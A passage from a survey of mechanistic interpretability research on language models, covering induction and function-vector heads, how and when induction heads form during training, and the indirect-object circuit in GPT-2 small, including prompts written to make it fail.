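Two research groups had meanwhile found a different mechanism for few-shot learning. They averaged the outputs of certain attention heads over many prompts for one task, such as giving a country's capital. When they added the resulting vector to the model's activations on a prompt without useful examples, the model still performed the task. They called it a function vector, and the heads that produce it are now called function-vector heads. A function vector carries information about which task to do, not where in the prompt to find something to copy.

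Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much this raised the model's score for the right answer.

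The induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2 per cent on both scores, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But the two scores were correlated, and in most models the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing many induction heads will therefore also remove some function-vector heads.

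Yin and Steinhardt corrected for this by ablating induction heads except those that were also in the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads, then doing the reverse. They tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially, and the gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had a similar effect. The paper reports these accuracies as curves and gives no summary figure for the drop.

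The result was reversed on Olsson and colleagues' measure, which Yin and Steinhardt call the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had a greater effect than removing function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In models below 160 million parameters, neither had a clear effect beyond that of random ablation. This contrasts with the strong results in 2022, but those came from still smaller models, mostly without MLP layers, and from ablations that held the attention patterns fixed.

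Yin and Steinhardt think earlier ablations, including Crosbie and Shutova's, credited induction heads with effects that came from heads with both roles. The choice of tasks may be another reason for the disagreement. Crosbie and Shutova's prompts contain the correct label somewhere in the examples, so a model can answer by finding the right example and copying its label. But a model that is shown Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, and is then given Egypt, has to answer "Cairo", a word that is not in the prompt.

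*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this reading. Models had to learn to predict synthetic token sequences from context. Ablating all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance and severely impaired a model with 3 billion. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that induction heads divide further into two types. Some copy single tokens and are vital for reproducing nonsense, while others copy whole words or concepts and are responsible for tasks like translating a word. When the token-level heads were ablated, models paraphrased text instead of copying it word for word. On Feucht and colleagues' account, mostly different heads do the two jobs in parallel, whereas Olsson and colleagues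 had suggested that the same heads might do both.

### Training with little reason to copy

Induction heads might still be necessary for few-shot learning because of their role during training. In the training snapshots released with the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which then declined. No head made the opposite change. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning induction helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Ablating induction heads in a finished model can't test this, because the function-vector heads have already formed by then.

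Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the induction-head claim by reducing the training incentive to copy. Whenever a pair of tokens had already occurred in the text, they left the second token of the repeated pair out of the training loss, which excluded 31.7 per cent of positions. For example, a second "Dursleys" stayed in the input, but predicting its ending from the first no longer lowered the loss. They trained a one-billion-parameter model this way on 41.7 billion tokens, and an ordinary model on the same data for comparison.

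The ordinary model developed 12 heads that gave more than 80 per cent of their attention to the token an induction head should find. The modified model developed only one, and its accuracy at continuing repeated random tokens was 66 per cent lower. Having fewer tokens to learn from did not cause this gap. Şahin and colleagues trained a third model with the same number of positions left out at random, and after 5,000 steps it continued random sequences with 93.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 per cent for the ordinary model and 13.3 per cent for the modified one.

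Few-shot learning still developed. On 34 tasks meant to require an answer that is not in the prompt, the modified model averaged 19.5 per cent and the ordinary one 20.6 per cent. But some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues chose examples that never had the same answer as the question, the modified model scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary one fell to 15.1. On three tasks with whole sentences as inputs, this change cut the ordinary model's score from 39.2 to 4.7 per cent, so most of its apparent skill there had come from copying answers. The two models began to learn the tasks at similar points in training.

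These results are evidence against the stepping-stone conjecture but do not refute it, because the modified model kept some ability to copy, and even a weak induction mechanism might be enough to help function-vector heads form. Şahin and colleagues also trained a stricter version, which left out pairs of similar tokens as well as identical ones and reduced random copying by 89 per cent. When the examples did not contain the answer, this version still beat the ordinary model on 16 of the 26 tasks where the two differed significantly. The main comparison uses one training run per condition, though two further runs and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends. Absolute accuracy is low, and larger models might learn harder tasks in another way.

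The same experiment explains why the token-loss difference jumps. The difference rose suddenly in the ordinary model, as it had in 2022, and got worse over training in the modified one. When Şahin and colleagues computed it only at positions where copying could not give the right token, the ordinary model's jump disappeared and the two models were statistically indistinguishable on this measure. The measure mostly tracks copying because ordinary text repeats so much.

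Olsson and colleagues' claim thus holds for the abrupt fall in loss over the course of a text and for tasks that a model can solve by matching and copying, but not as a general explanation of few-shot learning in larger models. Like the smeared-key experiment, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) tests what the heads are for. Training produced fewer induction heads when the architecture already did the copying. Models with 1.7 billion parameters and a built-in copying component developed 4 of them, against 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and copied random sequences better.

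### What delays the jump

Researchers might still be able to use the circuit to predict when induction heads will form, whatever the heads contribute to few-shot learning. To find the cause of the sudden jump, Singh and colleagues trained two-layer, attention-only transformers on images of handwritten characters rather than text. Each input contained two images, each followed by a label, and then a third image of the same character as one of the first two. The model had to give the matching label. The labels were randomized for each input, so memorizing them didn't help. The model first learned to guess between the two labels in the input, stayed at 50 per cent accuracy for a while, and then rose to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

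Their explanation is that the circuit has several parts that are useful only in combination. They illustrate it with a toy model whose output is a product of learned quantities. With single numbers a, b and c and a target T, gradient descent changes a at the rate

da/dt = (T − abc) · bc

Each of a, b and c hardly changes while the other two are close to zero. Once all three have grown a little, each makes the others grow faster and the error drops suddenly. Setting b and c to their final values at the start lets a approach its target smoothly, without a plateau.

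Singh and colleagues did the equivalent in the transformer using a method called clamping, which forces chosen activations to the values that a finished component would produce, starting from the first step of training. The rest of the model learns as usual. With the previous-token heads supplied, the jump took about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. When they supplied the entire matching computation, the model learned to copy smoothly, without a jump. They found that three parts together produce the jump: the previous-token head, the match between the current item and earlier ones, and the copying of the label to the output. Earlier work had mostly assumed that copying was easy to learn.

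The breakdown also explained delays in the jump. Increasing the number of characters slowed matching but not copying, increasing the number of labels slowed copying but not matching, and either change made the jump come later. Singh and colleagues infer that a larger vocabulary may delay induction heads in language models. That would be a prediction made in advance from the mechanism, but they ran no experiments on text.

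They also found that all eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some extent. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point because the others compensated, yet that head alone was enough for 98 per cent accuracy when the other seven were switched off. Ablating heads one at a time can therefore make an important mechanism look dispensable.

### A proof for a simplified transformer

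Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, simplified the problem further, enough to prove results about it. Their model receives N pairs of items and labels, all random vectors, and must output the label of one of the items. It has two attention layers with one head each and no MLP layers. Each layer's output is concatenated to the residual stream rather than added to it.

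The model has 28D² weights, where D is the length of each vector, or 280,000 weights if D is 100. Muşat and colleagues proved that training can move these weights in only 19 independent directions, whatever the size of D or N. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that every training step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that rotating the data doesn't change their distribution. Rotation leaves the zero weights unchanged, and under these assumptions it also leaves each training update unchanged. The weights therefore remain combinations of the few simple patterns that rotation doesn't change.

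In experiments, only three of the 19 quantities became large, and each corresponds to a step of the induction algorithm:

| Quantity | What it does | Time to emerge with N pairs |
|---|---|---|
| γ | outputs the label that the second layer retrieves | proportional to N |
| β | makes the question attend to the label whose item matches | proportional to N² |
| α | makes each label attend to the item just before it | proportional to N² |

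When they held the other 16 at zero, the head emerged in almost the same way, even slightly faster. The claim that three dimensions are enough is therefore an experimental finding. The times in the last column come from a separate proof for a model with only those three dimensions. The proof also assumes that all the vectors are at right angles to one another and the question always concerns the last pair.

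Before the layers learn where to attend, they return an average of everything in the context. With N pairs in the context, the right label makes up about 1/N of that average, which is enough for γ to start growing first. β starts later because the weak signal from the untrained first layer adds another factor of 1/N, making its gradient proportional to 1/N². α grows quickly once both are in place, so the whole head takes time proportional to N² to form. Muşat and colleagues confirmed this scaling in simulations.

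### Forecasting the jump in ordinary pretraining

In language models, longer contexts have the opposite effect on the number of training steps. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained GPT-2-style models of 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, varying the number of texts per training step (the batch size B) and their length in tokens (the context size C). They added released Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters and fitted a formula for the number of steps before induction heads begin to form:

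steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

For 1,024-token texts, this gives about 2,800 steps (46 million tokens) in batches of 16, and about 780 steps (410 million tokens) in batches of 512. Model size made no significant difference. The range of 1 to 3 billion tokens that Olsson and colleagues reported for their small models may therefore reflect their training settings more than any fixed property of transformers.

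According to the formula, doubling the context length cuts the number of training steps by about a third, whereas Muşat and colleagues' result implies that it quadruples them. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another synthetic study. A longer context makes the right token harder to find, but it also gives the model more tokens per step and more repeated pairs to learn from. In ordinary text, these benefits seem to outweigh the added difficulty. Muşat and colleagues' setting has neither benefit, because each step already averages over all possible data and every context contains exactly one useful match. Their proof explains part of what happens in pretraining, but its quadratic law would predict the number of steps there poorly.

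The formula's predictions correlate with the observed token counts at r = 0.986. The runs behind this figure also helped to set the formula's constants, and fitting them is easier than predicting new runs, though fits with other random seeds were similar. The formula also requires no knowledge of the circuit, since anyone who could detect the jump could have found the formula by varying the training settings.

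Aoyama and colleagues' experiments on repetition relate more closely to the mechanism. An induction head is useful only if a token that reappears is often followed by the same token as before. The researchers generated training text in which they controlled how often tokens reappeared and how often the same token followed. When a tenth of the tokens were repeats, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30 per cent of the time, but not at 10 or 20 per cent. At 10 per cent, they never formed, however often tokens reappeared. Şahin and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Wang and Murfet (2026), who made induction heads form earlier, later or not at all in a 3-million-parameter language model by changing the weight of selected tokens in training.

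Knowing when induction heads will form is not enough to predict whether in-context learning will later fade, hold steady or improve. In 2023, Singh and colleagues reported that in-context learning can appear during training and then fade as training continues. In their setting, the model could solve the task in more than one way, and it may come to rely on information stored in its weights instead of on the examples. Singh's later task with handwritten characters ruled out that alternative by randomizing the labels. In the language models of 2022, the token-loss difference stayed roughly constant after its initial jump. In the Pythia models, few-shot accuracy continued to rise while induction scores levelled off or declined slightly.

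## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small and the prompts built to mislead it, 2022

Induction heads are also part of a larger circuit in GPT-2 small, an ordinary language model rather than a toy one. In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced the model's computation from input to answer as it completed "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They then used what they had learned to write prompts that should make the model fail.

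### The task

In the example, John is the subject of the second clause and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification. They generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in places, objects and two names from a list of 100 English first names. Either name could come first. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3 per cent of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, which would make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The indirect object had an average probability of 49 per cent, since many other words could also come next.

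A human reader knows that John is giving the drink and is unlikely to give it to himself. Wang and colleagues propose that the model uses a cruder algorithm:

1. Find the names in the sentence: Mary, John, John.
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

Both methods give the right answer on every sentence in the dataset, so the model's accuracy there can't show which one it uses.

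### Seven classes of heads

The proposed circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Wang and colleagues sort them into seven classes, according to what they do and at which token:

| Class | Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | attend to the first "John" and mark the name as repeated |
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | record that "John" came just before |
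| Induction | 4 | second "John" | attend to "went" and also mark "John" as repeated |
| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | mostly take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

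The S in "S-inhibition" stands for subject. The S-inhibition heads move information about the repeated name from the second "John" to the end of the sentence, where it changes what the name movers attend to. On repeated text, the induction heads would normally raise the logit of "went", the word that followed "John" last time. Here, later heads instead use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John".

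### Path patching

Ordinary patching measures a head's total effect. If patching an early head changes the answer, the change may have passed through any of the heads in later layers. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure how one head, the sender, affects a chosen later component, the receiver, without going through other heads. It takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the original sentence and save all the activations.
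2. Run the same sentence with three unrelated names and save those activations too.
3. Run the original again with the sender's output from the second run, holding every other head to its output from the first. Record what the receiver would now get as input.
4. Run the original once more with this input inserted at the receiver, and let everything after it respond normally.

If the logit difference falls a lot in the last run, the path from sender to receiver matters. The third run recomputes the MLP layers, so a path can pass through them. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

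Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer. With the final residual stream as the receiver, they found three heads that strongly increased the logit difference and two that strongly reduced it. The first three, which they called name movers, gave "Mary" 59 per cent of their attention on average. To check that these three heads copy names in general, they multiplied the representations of many names by each head's output matrices. The name was among the top five tokens over 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

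Wang and colleagues next searched for heads that directly affect the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They then searched for heads that affect the S-inhibition heads' values, and found two duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first, and two induction heads, which attend to "went". Two previous-token heads were found to affect the induction heads' keys. A further search found one more duplicate-token head and two more induction heads, which they call "fuzzy" because their attention patterns are less clear.

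Other researchers widely adopted the method. *The Same But Different* (2024), a comparison of language models trained on different languages, calls it the most standard and widely accepted technique in mechanistic interpretability. The method shows which heads matter, but researchers need other experiments to learn what those heads do.

### A name or a position

The S-inhibition heads might tell the name movers to avoid the word "John" or to avoid the place where "John" first appeared. To separate these possibilities, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name is still "John", but its first occurrence has moved. If the sentence has two new names in the original pattern, the position is right and the name is irrelevant. If Mary gives the drink in the original sentence,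 both the name and the position are reversed. Combining such changes gave six logit differences:

| Repeated name in the altered sentence | Same position | Opposite position |
|---|---|---|
| Same name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these values with an average error of 7 per cent of the original logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · name

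Here "position" is 1 if the position is the same and −1 if it is reversed. "Name" is 1 for the same name, 0 for a random one and −1 for the other name. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the main part of the signal as steering the name movers' attention away from whichever name came first, or whichever came second.

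The last value in the table comes from the clearest case of control over the model's answer. By changing the output of four heads, Wang and colleagues made GPT-2 small score "John" above "Mary" by almost as much as it had scored "Mary" above "John".

They also traced the position signal to the duplicate-token and induction heads. Reversing the position in these heads' outputs had at least 88 per cent of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the repeated name had less than 8 per cent. They did not work out how the heads encode the position, but they think the signal gives the distance between the two occurrences of "John" rather than an absolute position, because making the sentence's opening longer had almost no effect on the logit difference.

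### Heads that oppose the answer and heads that step in

The two negative name movers attend to names just as the name movers do, but they lower the logits of those names. Wang and colleagues guessed that this makes the model less confident and so limits its loss when it is wrong. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied one of the two on ordinary web text. They found that when earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it would lower "love", which leaves more probability for "war". This mechanism explained 76.9 per cent of the head's effect.

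In the Mary and John sentence, the name movers raise the logit of "Mary", so the negative heads lower it, though not by enough to change the answer. McDougall and colleagues also found that removing the head's direct effect makes the model underconfident instead of overconfident. This fits the earlier guess, but they note that it could be a by-product rather than the reason the head exists. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports a negative head in the larger GPT-2 medium that lowers the subject's logit instead, which helps the model answer correctly.

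Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now copied the name. Wang and colleagues kept the eight with the largest effects that were not already in another class, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to "John".

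With the name movers gone, the negative heads suppress "Mary" less because there is less of a prediction to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the compensation to this effect. They also found that the backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, so they attend to it more once the name movers are gone.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads resulted from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards spare capacity. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported similar compensation in language models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reported it in several model families when single heads were ablated on ordinary text. The compensation varied a lot between prompts. It was generally incomplete but sometimes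 exceeded the loss.

### How complete the circuit is

When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit but left all the MLP layers in place, the logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance. Removing any one MLP layer except the first had little effect, but removing all of them after the first changed the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit's 26 heads therefore depend on MLP layers whose role nobody had yet explained.

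High faithfulness can also hide missing parts. Suppose a model has two identical circuits for a task and needs only one of them. Either would perform perfectly on its own, but an explanation that described only one would be incomplete. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a second test, completeness, which asks whether the circuit and the full model still behave alike after losing the same heads. If F is the average logit difference, M the model, C the circuit and K a set of heads in the circuit, then

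incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every possible K. There are about 67 million sets of 26 heads, so they could try only a few. The scores were small for ten random sets and for each class of heads. They then ran a greedy search, which builds a set one head at a time and each time picks, from a random sample, the head that increases the score most. This found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. It is a coincidence that this figure equals the one for faithfulness. With those heads gone, the circuit and the model no longer perform the task to anything like the same degree.

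One of the sets consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The sets mix several classes of head, and Wang and colleagues couldn't say what was missing from their explanation. The sets came from a greedy search for the worst cases, so these scores don't measure typical damage, but they show that the circuit can be a poor guide to what the model will do after several heads are removed.

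A comparison with a simpler circuit shows that faithfulness alone establishes little. The simpler circuit had 13 heads, none of them backup or negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. But it did much worse than the 26-head circuit when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads. Both circuits did about equally badly when the heads removed were those found by the greedy search.

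*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this incompleteness to the search method. Researchers usually start with a normal run and disrupt one part at a time. This finds components that are all needed together, but it can miss some that can replace one another, because disrupting one leaves the others working. Starting with a disrupted run and restoring parts can instead miss some components that are all needed together, so Chen and colleagues combine the two methods. Wang and colleagues used path patching in the first way, which fits with the fact that they found the backup heads only after removing the name movers.

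Their third test, minimality, checks whether the circuit contains unnecessary heads. For each head, they looked for a set of other heads whose removal would expose that head's effect. Once those were removed, removing the head too changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value in every case, although two of the backup heads barely reached this level.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied stricter tests to the connections between components. They found that about 20 per cent of the circuit's connections could be removed without reducing its faithfulness. This is compatible with the earlier result, since a head can be unnecessary while the rest of the circuit is intact but still matter once other heads are removed. The circuit also failed a test of whether it and the full model outperform each other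 equally often. When they removed the circuit, the rest of the model still carried information about the task. Yet the circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90 per cent of the model's connections.

### Repeating the indirect object

If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should have trouble when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore added a short sentence naming the indirect object again. In one example, John and Mary go to the store, the added sentence is "Mary had a good day", and the prompt ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct answer is still "Mary". They used five such sentences, including "Mary was tired" and "Mary was enjoying the situation", and chose them to be unrelated to the rest of the text.

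The extra sentence might also confuse the model just by making the prompt longer or separating the names from the question. To control for this, the researchers put the subject's name in the extra sentence, replacing "Mary had a good day" with "John had a good day". "John" then appeared three times and "Mary" once.

| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the indirect object | Model prefers the subject |
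|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Indirect object repeated | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |
| Subject repeated again (control) | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |

Adding a sentence that repeated the indirect object made the model prefer the wrong name in almost a quarter of prompts, over 30 times as often as before. Control prompts, in which the added sentence repeated the other name, were slightly easier than the ordinary ones, so the errors depend on which name is repeated, not on the presence of an extra sentence. This result is better controlled than the 2 in 5 success rate for the activation-atlas patches, which had no equally close control.

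### What the circuit contributed

Wang and colleagues present the prompts as a consequence of the circuit, and the direction of the effect follows from it. They didn't predict the size of the effect or say how many other kinds of prompt they tried. Taken literally, the three-step algorithm would discard both names and leave them equally probable. But "Mary" was still more probable than "John" in more than three-quarters of the prompts, and the average logit difference of 1.23 corresponds to "Mary" being about 3.4 times as probable.

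The behaviour of the individual heads suggests a less drastic failure than the algorithm does. At the last "John", the duplicate-token heads can still find the first "John", and the S-inhibition heads can still pass on its position. The second "Mary" may produce a competing signal. Wang and colleagues saw that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as to the last "John", which would fit this. But they report no ablations or patching on these prompts to show that this attention causes the errors, and they say they don't fully understand the mechanism. None of the sentences they used to derive the circuit had two repeated names.

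The control doesn't settle the mechanism either. A model that simply favoured the less frequently mentioned name would also do well on the ordinary and control prompts and badly when both names appeared twice. The prediction uses only the general idea that the model detects repetition, and none of the details about the 26 heads, so someone who guessed that idea could have written the same prompts without examining the model. Wang and colleagues concede that the examples are simple enough to find without the circuit, given enough effort, and they did not compare their approach with a search that used only the model's outputs. A prediction based on the position signal would have been much harder to guess.

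The circuit did give researchers a reason to try these prompts first, because it was evidence, before the experiment, that the model relied on repetition rather than on who was giving and who was receiving. The model's 99.3 per cent accuracy could not show this.

A circuit is always found on a particular set of inputs, so how far the explanation extends beyond them is a separate question. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023), which extends the method to test claims about any set of paths, treats the choice of dataset as part of the behaviour being explained. Wang and colleagues measured how the full model handled a repeated indirect object, but they did not test whether their 26 heads alone would make the same mistakes. Other researchers later did.

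## Testing and reusing the indirect-object circuit, 2023 to 2026

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested whether a circuit derived from one kind of sentence still matched the model on another. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they ran prompts like the misleading ones from 2022 on both the full GPT-2 small and the isolated circuit. Some other researchers used the circuit to correct errors on a different task, and others looked for the same kinds of heads in other models.

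### Prompts that the algorithm can't solve

Nainani and colleagues generated 200 prompts of each of three kinds. The base prompts follow the original pattern. The DoubleIO prompts (IO stands for indirect object) repeat the indirect object by adding the clause "Mary was happy" between the mention of the store and "John gave a drink to". The TripleIO prompts also add "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" appears three times and "John" twice. The right answer is always "Mary".

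Taken literally, the three-step algorithm from 2022 would discard both names on a DoubleIO prompt. For TripleIO prompts, Nainani and colleagues assume that the algorithm suppresses the most repeated name, which would make it output "John".

| Measure | Base | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, full model | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Logit difference, isolated circuit | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
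| Faithfulness | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, so the ideal value is 1. A value above 1 means the circuit does better on the task than the model it is supposed to explain.

The full model did worse on the new prompts but still preferred "Mary" on average. Nainani and colleagues report that it prefers the right name about 89 per cent of the time on DoubleIO prompts. They seem to have calculated this from the average logit difference rather than by counting prompts, because a difference of 2.1 gives "Mary" about 89 per cent of the probability that the two names share. The figure therefore can't be compared directly with the 2022 count by Wang and colleagues, in which the model preferred the wrong name on 23.4 per cent of similar prompts. Wang and colleagues also found a lower average logit difference, 1.23. The two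 groups added different sentences, so the size of the effect may depend on the wording.

The TripleIO result is also evidence against the idea that the model just predicts whichever name appears less often in the prompt. That rule would predict "John" on a TripleIO prompt, but GPT-2 small still favoured "Mary".

### Why the isolated circuit did better than the model

Wang and colleagues derived the circuit from sentences that repeat only "John". It therefore includes paths for detecting repetition that start at the second "John", but none that start at a second "Mary". Running the circuit on its own ablates everything outside it.

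On a DoubleIO prompt, the duplicate-token heads in the full model detect that both "Mary" and "John" are repeated. In the isolated circuit, ablation replaces the signal from the second "Mary" with an average, so only the signal about "John" remains. The S-inhibition heads then reduce the name movers' attention to "John", and the circuit outputs "Mary" with near-perfect accuracy. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after their label for the second mention of the subject. It is an artefact of the evaluation method and does not happen in the full model.

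They traced the effect through individual heads. In the full model, one S-inhibition head attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it gives "John" more than twice as much attention. One duplicate-token head and two induction heads shift in the same direction. Two other S-inhibition heads attend mainly to "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still does fairly well.

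Nainani and colleagues then restored the missing paths. Adding ten connections that start at the second "Mary" lowered the circuit's logit difference on DoubleIO prompts from 2.722 to 1.621, for a faithfulness of 0.765. For TripleIO prompts, they added 20 connections and reached a logit difference of 0.974, about 0.79 of the model's value. Connections from the first "Mary" made little difference on DoubleIO prompts, and connections from other words made the circuit match the model less closely.

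Path patching likewise showed that the heads that signal the repetition of "John" also signal the repetition of "Mary", with the opposite effect on the answer. This is causal evidence, missing in 2022, that the second "Mary" interferes through the S-inhibition heads.

### The heads and the algorithm

The circuits for DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts contain the same 26 heads as the original circuit and all 110 of its connections. The DoubleIO circuit has 120 connections in total and the TripleIO circuit has 130, so the original connections make up 92 and 85 per cent of them, respectively.

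The list of heads therefore generalized better than the verbal algorithm. The heads did much the same jobs on prompts that had not been used to select them, but the algorithm gives no answer or a wrong one on some prompts that the model usually completes correctly. The algorithm also ignores the order of the names. GPT-2 small did better on DoubleIO prompts when "Mary" came before "John", and Nainani and colleagues found a previous-token head that attends mostly to whichever name came first. They suggest that this head helps determine which of the two repeated names the model suppresses, but their evidence is mainly its attention pattern. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), which used sparse autoencoder features, also found subtle differences between the circuits for the two name orders in ordinary prompts, although the heads closely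 matched the published ones.

The original circuit would have been a poor guide to the model's errors, because anyone who ran it alone on the misleading prompts would have expected almost none. On TripleIO prompts, the circuit's logit difference was slightly higher than on base prompts, while the full model's fell by almost two-thirds. The verbal algorithm does predict a failure, though it exaggerates it. The refitted circuits match the model better only because Nainani and colleagues fitted them to the new prompts, and these circuits still leave out more than a fifth of the logit difference.

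### Using the circuit to correct another task

A year earlier, in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick had found essentially the same circuit in GPT-2 medium for sentences like the one about Mary and John. They then looked for a different task that might use it.

In their version of the Colored Objects task, each prompt gives one solved example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one in only 49.6 per cent of 1,000 prompts, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing among the three.

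Path patching showed that the model handles the two tasks similarly. In both, some heads detect a repeated word and mover heads copy an answer from the prompt. Among the most important 2 per cent of heads for each task, 25 of 32 were the same, an overlap of 78 per cent. Only 17 per cent of the components used to complete a range of years with a later year, and 25 per cent of those used to name a country's capital, also belonged to the indirect-object circuit.

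In the indirect-object task, the model uses the repeated "John" to identify the name to avoid, while in the colour task it uses the repeated "pencil" to identify the object whose colour it should copy. The S-inhibition heads were active on the colour task too, but they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example. Because they didn't single out the wrong colours, they slightly reduced the logit difference.

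The researchers thought these heads would help if they attended to the right places. At the last token of the prompt, they forced three S-inhibition heads and one negative name mover to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours, "black" and "yellow" in the example. They left the weights unchanged and let the rest of the model run as usual. Accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent. Redirecting only the S-inhibition heads gave 81.5 per cent, and redirecting only the negative name mover gave 78.1.

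These figures are accurate, and the intervention is useful as a test of a prediction about how the heads interact. It isn't a usable repair, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong, and therefore which was right, to redirect the heads. They call it a proof of concept.

Redirecting the negative name mover is a weak test, because this head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at wrong answers was bound to help. The S-inhibition heads are a better test, because if they work as they do in the indirect-object circuit, redirecting them should change where the mover heads attend. The mover heads did attend less to the wrong colours, by 8.7 per cent on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The researchers measured these changes on the 496 prompts that the model had already answered correctly. They don't report pointing other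 heads at the wrong colours for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on choosing these three heads.

They found that the intervention caused no new mistakes within the task, but they report no tests on other tasks or on ordinary text. Such tests would be hard to design because the intervention is defined only for prompts in which someone has marked the wrong answers.

### From heads to directions in the weights

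Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, went on to look for the signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. Elhage and colleagues had measured how strongly one head feeds another by multiplying their matrices:

composition score = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖)

Here ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The score had worked in toy models, but in GPT-2 small it was too noisy to pick out heads known to interact. Merullo and colleagues therefore split each head's matrix into 64 simple parts, each writing along a single direction in the residual stream, and scored them separately. In each S-inhibition head, one or two parts stood out. For one head, the strongest part scored five standard deviations above the average.

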